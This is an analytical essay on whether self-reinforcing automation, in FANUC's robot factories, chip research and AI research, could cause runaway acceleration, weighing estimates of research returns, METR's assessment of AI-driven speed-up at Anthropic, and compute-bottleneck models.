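Forethought accounts for some of these limits when it estimates r for chip technology. It starts from about 5, the inverse of a β of 0.2, and lowers this to 3 by assuming that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips also let companies train more capable AI, and finally reduces it to about 4 because easy improvements are running out. From this, Forethought gives a rough 65 percent chance that automated chip research alone could sustain acceleration. The doubling is the least certain step, and without it the final figure would be about 2.

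The starting value may also be out of date, since it describes a period when transistor counts doubled every two years. If the doubling time is now four years and research effort still grows by 7 percent a year, β is about 0.4 and r starts at 2.5. The same adjustments would lower r to about 2, or to 1 without the doubling, the threshold for acceleration.

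## Industrial robots: machines that build robots

Industrial robots are programmable machines, usually arms, that weld, paint, lift and assemble things in factories. They can do some of the work that still required people in the toolmakers' "unmanned" plants, such as loading parts and assembling machines. Robot makers have a stronger reason than toolmakers to automate their own factories, because they build in larger numbers. The Japanese company FANUC can build more than 15,000 robots a month, according to its *NEWS 2023-Ⅲ* (2023), compared with the 250 machine tools a month at Yamazaki's Minokamo plant.

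### Inside FANUC's factories

FANUC makes robots, the motors and electronics inside them, and machine tools. Its *Integrated Report 2025* (2025) dates the company's first unmanned night machining to 1980, and *Fanuc switches to robot assembly* (Hartley, 1983) describes a new factory where many robots assembled motors. This feedback loop is therefore more than 40 years old. By 2002, the company had robot cells that could run for 720 hours without people.

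The machining of parts is highly automated. At a plant in Tsukuba that opened in 2018, robots pick rough parts out of jumbled piles, load them into machine tools and remove the sharp edges left by cutting. A conveyor takes the finished parts to the robot factory next door. The plant has 13 groups of machines with four to six robots each, so only 52 to 78 robots tend its machine tools. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* lists visual checks and screw inspection as still difficult to automate.

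The table combines this account with FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* and the short descriptions in FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*.

| Stage | What robots and other machines do | Remaining manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Parts for robots | Load machine tools, remove sharp edges, measure parts | Some inspection |
| Parts for motors | Everything from supplying material to shipping | None listed |
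| Motors | Fetch parts, assemble, test and package | Some, since FANUC claims only "a high level of automation" |
| Amplifiers that power the motors | Everything from mounting circuit boards to testing | None listed |
| Finished robots | Part of the assembly, transport, test runs | The rest of the assembly |

Final assembly is the least automated stage. Robots do it in some cells, but the Tsukuba robot factory also has a manual process, where collaborative robots (which can safely work next to people) help tighten bolts. In an interview in Controls Drives Automation's *Leading by example*, FANUC's Shinichi Tanzawa calls the company's production "almost completely automated and robotised", which describes motors and amplifiers better than finished robots. Tanzawa also says that most people in the factories now work as engineers, whose work is still a human input.

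FANUC buys some parts from outside companies. A robot's joints need reducers, precise gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. FANUC's list of factories includes none for reducers, so suppliers probably make at least some of them. If those suppliers use more manual work than FANUC does, the share of work that is automated is lower for a whole robot than in FANUC's own factories.

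These factories have also improved with experience. The Tsukuba robot factory can produce about 50 percent more than FANUC originally planned, after a series of process changes such as using past quality data to shorten test runs. In 2016, FANUC opened a building at another automated plant, for welding, with 25 percent more capacity than a predecessor of similar size. These gains don't show that robots caused the improvement.

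### Growth in the number of robots

If robots were greatly speeding up their own production, the number of robots should be growing at a rising rate. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Forethought put the most recent doubling time at six years. The stock grew by 9 percent in 2025, and at that rate it would take eight years to double again.

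Factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year, but the stock rose by only about 410,000. Nearly a third of the new robots therefore replaced old ones.

China accounted for all of the growth in industrial robot installations. The world total for 2024 was 542,000, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The next year, installations rose by 20 percent to 354,000 in China and stayed just under 250,000 in the rest of the world. They fell by 19 percent in Japan, where FANUC has its highly automated factories. Demand for robots explains this pattern better than feedback does, since feedback in production would not favour buyers in one country.

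A longer record gives the same impression. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that yearly production of robotic arms doubles about every eight years. Production had long been flat before China's factory building set off new growth in the 2010s. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, implying that growth would slow to about 7 percent a year.

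### Prices and learning rates

The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Dividing that by the 542,000 robots installed in 2024 gives about $31,000 per robot.

As with machine tools, improvements in the product make this average a poor measure of progress. FANUC raised the load that one of its collaborative robots can lift from 35 to 50 kilograms without changing its mechanical parts, and owners of the older version can get the increase through a software update. If the price stayed the same, an unadjusted price series would show no progress, even though the price per kilogram of lifting capacity fell by 30 percent. The average can also overstate progress, because it falls when customers shift toward small arms, even if no model has become cheaper.

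Forethought found no trustworthy data for an experience curve for robots. The only robot figure in its table comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide the raw data. The figure implies a learning rate of 50 percent, meaning that costs halve with each doubling of production. That rate is at the top of the range for other kinds of hardware.

Even a high learning rate lowers costs slowly in a mature industry. FANUC shipped its millionth robot in 2023, and at 15,000 a month, doubling that total would take about five and a half years. If FANUC learned only from its own production, its costs would fall by 12 percent a year over that period at a learning rate of 50 percent, and by 4 percent a year at a rate of 20 percent.

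The robot's price is also only part of what a buyer pays. A working installation needs grippers, someone to program it, and often cameras and safety fences. If these additions cost $62,000 for a $31,000 robot, for example, halving the robot's price would reduce the total by only a sixth. The federation reports that easier programming and integration are lowering these other costs, but gives no figures. A robot maker that wants to automate its own assembly line has to pay these costs too.

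### Forethought's forecast

Forethought estimates that if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, and robots did all the physical work, the number of robots would at first double about once a year. It bases this estimate on two calculations and calls the analysis a rough research note.

In 2022 American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of physical capital. At that rate, they would have doubled their capital in about two years if they had made nothing but new capital. Forethought shortens this to a year or less because it expects AI management to speed up production by a factor of two to four. Its estimate leaves out human labour, very roughly half of the cost, because it expects that running factories day and night would more than make up for the omission.

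This calculation leaves out a large part of the loop. Manufacturers' value added excludes the ore and electricity they buy, so the calculation omits the mines and power stations that a growing robot economy would have to build.

The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought multiplies this by three because a robot can work around the clock, and by two because AI direction would make it as productive as the best workers. A $100,000 robot doing $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. Accounting for building new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years. Having AI do the design and management work lowers it to about a year or less.

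The robot's price is the least reliable figure here, because $100,000 is the price of a present-day humanoid that cannot do the work. If a capable one cost $300,000 and were no more productive per hour than an average worker, it would do $120,000 worth of work a year and take two and a half years to pay for itself, even before counting the cost of new factories. Forethought's own estimates of the doubling time also vary, from around a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

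The forecast then has growth speed up as robots get cheaper. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their cost halves and their growth rate doubles. Applying the formula for the self-building factory to a first doubling of 12 months gives these results:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate | First four doubling times (months) | Time for endless doublings |
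|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |
| 3 | 21% | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6 | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 13% | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 7.7 years |

The range of one to five is a guess from other industries, based partly on the figures for research effort. Forethought also warns that one type of equipment with a worse experience curve could hold back the rest.

Extending the curves far enough gives impossible results. Forethought estimates that sunlight could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots. By then, on the fastest curve, their number would double in less than a second. Forethought instead bases its limit on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

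In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. The model of the self-building factory supports this view only if robots can supply everything robots need.

### Wartime production and factory construction

Denain and Rivière looked at how quickly industries expanded when demand suddenly jumped. The last column converts their growth figures into doubling times.

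| Product | Yearly growth in output before | During the surge | Doubling time during the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
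| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Output can therefore double in about a year with human workers and ordinary machines. But the wartime economies had the advantage of being able to convert existing factories, such as car plants. Denain and Rivière think a similar surge could double the output of mature types of robot every 10 to 16 months.

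Doubling yearly output is easier than doubling the number of robots in use. If installations of industrial robots doubled every year from 600,000, the stock of 5 million would still take more than two years to double. Doubling it in one year would require an immediate eightfold increase in output.

New factories also take time to build. Denain and Rivière estimate six to nine months in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. These times are compatible with a yearly doubling, but not with the acceleration that Forethought expects soon. In the middle row of the forecast table, the fourth doubling takes six months, so by then robots would have to build factories faster than anyone does today. Forethought acknowledges that building this fast would be very expensive without better technology.

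Reducers are the component closest to being a bottleneck. The world's current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any, and robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, since reducers don't require the extreme precision of computer chips. They think humanoid production could plausibly grow from about 200,000 a year to between 5 and 10 million a year by the end of 2030 if highly capable robots appeared at the end of 2027.

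That would mean a doubling every six to eight months, although Denain and Rivière mostly leave robots that build robots out of their analysis. While there are few robots, people can expand production as fast as Forethought expects robots that build robots to expand it. A yearly doubling would therefore not be evidence that the feedback loop had started.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Humanoid production is already growing this fast. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that companies shipped almost 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, which means shipments doubled about every five months.

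The exact number is uncertain. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives other counts for the same period, ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. An industry official quoted by Liao (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* gives a still higher figure for China. Definitions also differ. The International Federation of Robotics counts robots without legs as humanoids but excludes consumer and military ones.

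Few of these robots work in factories. Manufacturing received 13 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, or about 3,000 robots, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in a Chinese report (Yang, 2026). More than 60 percent went to entertainment, education, research and data collection. One model tests tablet computers at a factory in Nanchang, but carmakers in Reuters' report have fewer than 100 robots in each trial. The federation says humanoids often need a person to operate them remotely (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, LiveNews.co.nz, 2026).

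Humanoids therefore contribute very little to their own growth, which comes mainly from investment and a low starting point. Forecasters expect this growth to slow. Reuters cites a Bank of America estimate of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, a doubling about every 13 months.

### How much robots contribute to the cost of a robot

A rough calculation suggests why four decades of robots building robots have had so little visible effect. Suppose a company uses 5,000 robots to build 180,000 a year, and each robot costs $31,000 and lasts ten years. Wear on the 5,000 robots costs $15.5 million a year, or $86 for each robot built, which is about 0.3 percent of its price. Even if installation and programming triple that figure, it stays below 1 percent, so getting the 5,000 robots for free would hardly make new robots cheaper.

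Robots save money mainly by replacing workers, and a factory can replace each worker only once. Once the workers are replaced, most of the cost is materials, bought parts, machine tools, buildings and engineers. Like chip design software, robots can do a large share of the work while making up a tiny share of the cost.

Robot production has not accelerated in a way that suggests feedback, and an effect on cost this small would be undetectable amid changes in quality and model mix. The automated share has been too small to show whether a complete loop would change the cost curve. The record is therefore only weak evidence against Forethought's forecast, which assumes that robots would also make the parts, machines and buildings. It is much stronger evidence that automating the robot factory alone is not enough.

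## How strong the feedback in AI research is

The automated share is already much larger in AI research than in robot production. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI completed 1 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August.

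If the share reached 100 percent, progress would accelerate only if the returns to research (r), the number of times the technology doubles when research effort doubles, were above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies by researchers at Epoch AI and Forethought which found that software has diminishing returns, so its progress would slow if research effort stayed constant, as it would in agriculture or chips. A runaway therefore depends on how much research effort better software adds.

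### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew over the same years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, measures effort by the number of human researchers in the field. It finds that software has probably improved faster than this number has grown, so r is probably above 1, and it gives a range of 0.5 to 2.

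Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for Epoch AI in 2025, covering computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90 percent interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below it.

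All these results depend heavily on what counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill measured it by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year while the number of these researchers grows by 80 percent, r is ln 3 / ln 1.8, or about 1.9. If total research effort also tripled, because computing power for experiments grew faster than the number of researchers, r would be only 1. Cunningham and colleagues assume roughly this, so they use an r of 1.

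Chan and colleagues discuss several other possible errors. A count of authors in one subfield leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped, and if their number grew at a different rate, the estimate of r will be wrong. Rapid growth in computing power may have made r look too high, since some advances, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which could make r look too low.

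Counting researchers also ignores differences in their ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, the research output from each unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher may add little, and a headcount could understate what a more capable one adds. Existing estimates of r combine the two effects.

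Davidson and colleagues find that feedback from software alone is near the threshold for runaway feedback, so the small amount of automation elsewhere in their six-year simulation could determine whether the total crosses it.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to calculate how quickly fully automated research could speed up. In Jones's equation these averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The growth rate of software quality A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.

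For the length of the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The next doublings take 3.4 months, 2.6, 2.0 and so on. Rounding up to nine doublings gives a total of

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The total depends heavily on the initial doubling time. The fall in the training needed to match GPT-2 corresponds to efficiency doubling about every nine months, and starting from that rate would double the total to nearly three years.

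The λ of 1.4 is also surprisingly high, since economists usually assume a value of 1 or less. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The table applies the same method to other values, with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| r | λ | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.4 | 17 months |
| 1.39 | 1 | 23 months |
| 1.39 | 0.5 | 44 months |
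| 1.9 | 1 | 14 months |
| 1.2 | 1 | 37 months |
| 1.05 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1 | Never, because progress slows down |

Every value of r in the table is within Eth and Davidson's range, so the evidence on r is compatible with a tenfold speed-up in little more than a year, one that takes a decade, or no such speed-up.

The calculation also assumes that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to software quality, and that r stays constant while software becomes about 360 times as good. It ignores possible shortages of data or computing power, which would slow or prevent the speed-up.

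The calculation may, however, overstate the time to the first doubling, because it starts from today's speed and full automation could raise that speed immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. If even a small part of that extra labour were useful, the first doubling would take much less than 4.5 months.

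### Fifteen percent per point

People still do much of the research, so the loop in 2026 is weaker than these calculations suggest. Cunningham and colleagues express its strength as the product of three numbers, which must be above 1 for self-sustaining acceleration:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the first number to 1. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which capability rises about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so a threefold improvement in algorithms, about a year's progress, adds 6.5 × ln 3, or roughly 7 points.

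Because r is 1, research effort must also triple for the next threefold improvement to arrive as quickly. If AI has to supply all of that increase, a 7-point gain in capability must triple research effort, which is about 15 percent per point with continuous compounding.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

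The 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the later points were probably worth more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Claude models from 2025 did better 50 percent of the time.

The threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ. Cunningham and colleagues list figures from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year for the most advanced models, though some cover only the first stage of training. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold rises to 18 percent with the lowest figure and falls to 7 percent with the highest. At 7 percent, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough.

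### Why estimates of the shortfall differ

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the feedback in AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce a runaway. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, less than a doubling would be enough. The same equation can produce either answer, depending on how one converts the use of AI into research effort.

The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) also gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, because of its small sample, the way its questions were framed and how hard people find it to judge such effects.

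Human labour is also only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. At that share, if AI makes researchers four times as productive and leaves the other inputs unchanged, total research effort grows by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

Another approach, as with chip design tools, treats AI's share of research spending as the share of research it automates. Cunningham and colleagues derive from older data that one point on the index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. If running them takes 10 percent of the research budget, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. The 10 percent is illustrative, because Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the real share.

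The table shows the results of these methods, along with Anthropic's figure for work that AI completes mostly by itself. A feedback strength of 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

| Measure of AI's contribution | Strength of the loop | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold productivity gain across all research | 0.56 | 1.8-fold |
| 26% of the work automated, with an r of 1.39 | 0.36 | 2.8-fold |
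| Fourfold gain in a third of research | 0.19 | 5.3-fold |
| 1.4-fold gain across all research | 0.14 | 7.3-fold |
| AI researchers at 10% of the budget | 0.10–0.20 | 5- to 10-fold |

The last three rows fall within Naam's range. They are probably more accurate for early 2026 than the first row, which relies on an inflated survey figure and applies it to computing power as well as people. But AI's role has been growing quickly. In the second row, the strength of the loop would have been only about 0.01 in March.

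### Two years of progress in one

Surveys and budgets measure the feedback loop indirectly. If AI is making research much faster, AI should be improving faster too. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for signs of this speedup. A small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If so, AI added about 0.7 times the earlier pace to Anthropic's rate of progress, which would otherwise have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

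The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give speed-ups from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, and including models from all developers gives 1.4-fold. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate also depends on when the new trend is assumed to begin. Anthropic published estimates in spring 2026 of 1.9-fold if it began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

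Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's narrower estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on more open-ended work may have been slower. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

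A rough calculation shows how much AI would have to contribute for METR's estimates to be right. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures in which training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 42 percent of the resulting growth in capability. For capability to grow 1.9 times as fast with no change in the growth of compute, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast as before. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, AI alone would have made algorithms improve about 2.7 times as fast.

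That is more than the earlier estimates of AI's contribution can easily explain. A fourfold gain in people's productivity, if it affects a third of research, adds only 60 percent to research effort. Either AI contributes much more than such estimates imply, or other causes explain more of the acceleration. In early 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* similarly concluded that the gain in researchers' productivity was probably too small to explain the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview. Only one of 18 researchers in an internal survey thought that this model could already replace an entry-level researcher.

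Even so, a speed-up of this size in one year is unusual. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. The index rises roughly with the logarithm of effective computing power, so METR's central estimate corresponds to growth that is already 1.9 times as fast. The records for machine tools, chips and robots contain no comparable jump that feedback would plausibly explain.

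Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

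Speed can double even if the loop's strength is below 1. At a strength of 0.5, a first gain of 50 percent in the growth rate would lead to further gains of 25 percent of the original rate, then 12.5 percent and so on, so the speed would level off near twice its original value.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data show a sharper change. Its *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gave a record of pretraining loss on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and main stage of training. METR calculated from this record, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

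Faster growth in the number of chips can't explain a change this large. Suppose each doubling of effective computing power lowers the loss by the same amount, which is more generous than the usual scaling laws. If effective computing power grew about 13-fold a year in the past, it would have to grow 13⁷-fold a year, or about 60 million-fold, for the loss to fall seven times as fast.

New training methods or better data are more likely explanations. Either can produce a sudden improvement, and people could have developed both. OpenAI's post also suggests that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which places the largest effects of feedback in the future. The record is therefore strong evidence that progress in one part of AI development has sped up, but only weak evidence that AI caused the speedup.

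Loss on code is also a narrow measure. A model trained on more or cleaner code could become much better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much at biology or at choosing research projects. And a sevenfold increase in how fast loss falls doesn't necessarily mean that capabilities are improving seven times as fast.

### Computing power, staff and data

Faster growth in chips and staff could explain an acceleration, but constant growth would not. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the cause at Anthropic.

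AI companies use computing power for experiments as well as for final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A company could run many more experiments, and hire more people to design them, without making its final training runs grow any faster. Anthropic had the money for both. According to Todd, its revenue grew in the first three months of 2026 at a rate that would multiply it 81-fold in a year. However, a shortage of chips limits how much computing power that money can buy.

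Data could matter as much as either. Recent progress in coding and mathematics has relied on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the successful ones. More tasks of this kind would raise scores fastest on well-specified problems, which are the problems METR's estimate covers. If people designed most of the new tasks, the improvement would look like the result of feedback when it wasn't. AI systems can also help design these tasks, and when they do, data becomes part of the feedback loop.

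Even if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, the feedback loop may not sustain it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Agents with that many more chips can do far more work even if they are no more capable than before. But OpenAI chose to give them those chips, so the extra work comes partly from outside the loop. The share also can't keep growing at that rate for long, since it can grow 100-fold again only if it is still 1 percent or less.

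The gains could also come from a few parts of AI development that are especially easy to automate. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a "growth spurt." Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no computing power, overall efficiency at most doubles, and further progress depends on the other process. Some components can also only improve by a fixed amount. For example, low-level code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

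According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Determining whether such an acceleration was self-sustaining would require comparing it with the growth in staff, experiments and computing power for AI agents. The companies publish little of this information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them in particular to disclose how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Those figures would replace the most uncertain assumption in the estimates of the loop's strength.

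## Scarce inputs and the time each cycle takes

Better software makes only some research inputs more plentiful, so it matters how a company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. A more efficient model lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but it doesn't supply more chips for their experiments. The experiments also take time, as does training the next model. A feedback loop can therefore slow down because an input runs short or because each cycle takes a minimum amount of time.

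### Unlimited researchers and a fixed number of chips

Economists use the constant-elasticity production function to describe how well one input can replace another. With research labour L and computing power K, it is

Y = [α · L^ρ + (1 − α) · K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, α is the weight of labour, and ρ (rho) measures how easily the inputs replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes L^α · K^(1−α), and extra labour always helps, though by less and less. If ρ is negative, a fixed supply of either input caps the pace of progress.

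Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) works through an example with equal weights, K fixed at 1 and ρ = −0.2. As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, and the formula approaches

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2^5 = 32

Unlimited research labour, however intelligent, would therefore make progress at most about 30 times as fast as today. The table shows how slowly the pace approaches this limit and how much the result depends on ρ.

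| Research labour (today = 1) | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI used −0.4, a value from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon end. Davidson says economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, but he expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. This is because those estimates measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and because long-run estimates tend to be closer to zero as firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful. He also finds the low ceilings implausible, since abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software.

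The first row of the table shows why this is hard to settle with data. Doubling the labour speeds up progress by 41, 40 or 38 percent. No realistic study could detect that difference, yet the three curves end up far apart. Davidson notes that in most studies the ratio of labour to capital changes by only about a factor of two. He thinks values between −0.2 and 0 give similar results early on, but with 1,000 times as much labour the results already differ by a factor of three.

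A reader's comment on the post also questions the example's assumption that today's mix of people and chips is balanced. If the same formula started from a world with today's chips and only one slow researcher, it would imply that adding billions of brilliant colleagues could make progress only a few times faster, which is absurd. The ceiling also depends on the weights, and at ρ = −0.2 it drops from 32 to 7.6 if computing power has a weight of two-thirds instead of a half.

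### What computing power does to r

Estimates of r for AI software that count only human researchers are mostly above 1. Ho and Whitfill also worked out what happens if research needs computing power for experiments. They used the middle case, ρ = 0:

E = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3)

As with chip design tools, the exponents come from shares of spending, and Ho and Whitfill put computing at roughly two-thirds. If K is fixed, doubling the quality of the software doubles the AI labour but adds only 26 percent to research effort (2^(1/3) = 1.26). The condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to

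r/3 > 1

This is the condition for partial automation with an automated share of one-third. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, so progress would slow even if AI did all the thinking. Only the top of their range for language models, 3.21, still meets the condition.

Davidson replies that the relevant input to research is experiments, not computing power itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles too, and the condition goes back to r > 1. On this view, the adjustment is wrong to hold the number of experiments fixed, because the loop increases it.

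The reply fails if the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Better algorithms don't increase how many such experiments a company can run, because the frontier advances as algorithms improve. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. At the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite for training runs and chips, the number of frontier-sized runs that the world's chips could support falls by about a quarter each year.

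The second answer is good evidence against a strict bottleneck but weaker evidence against a mild one. The number of researchers was growing quickly at the same time, which may have made up for the missing experiments. A few companies also hold a growing share of the world's chips, so the leading laboratories may not have faced the shortage that the world total suggests.

### Four laboratories, two answers

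Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how well computing power and labor substitute for each other in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per employee when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of computing. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one holds back the other.

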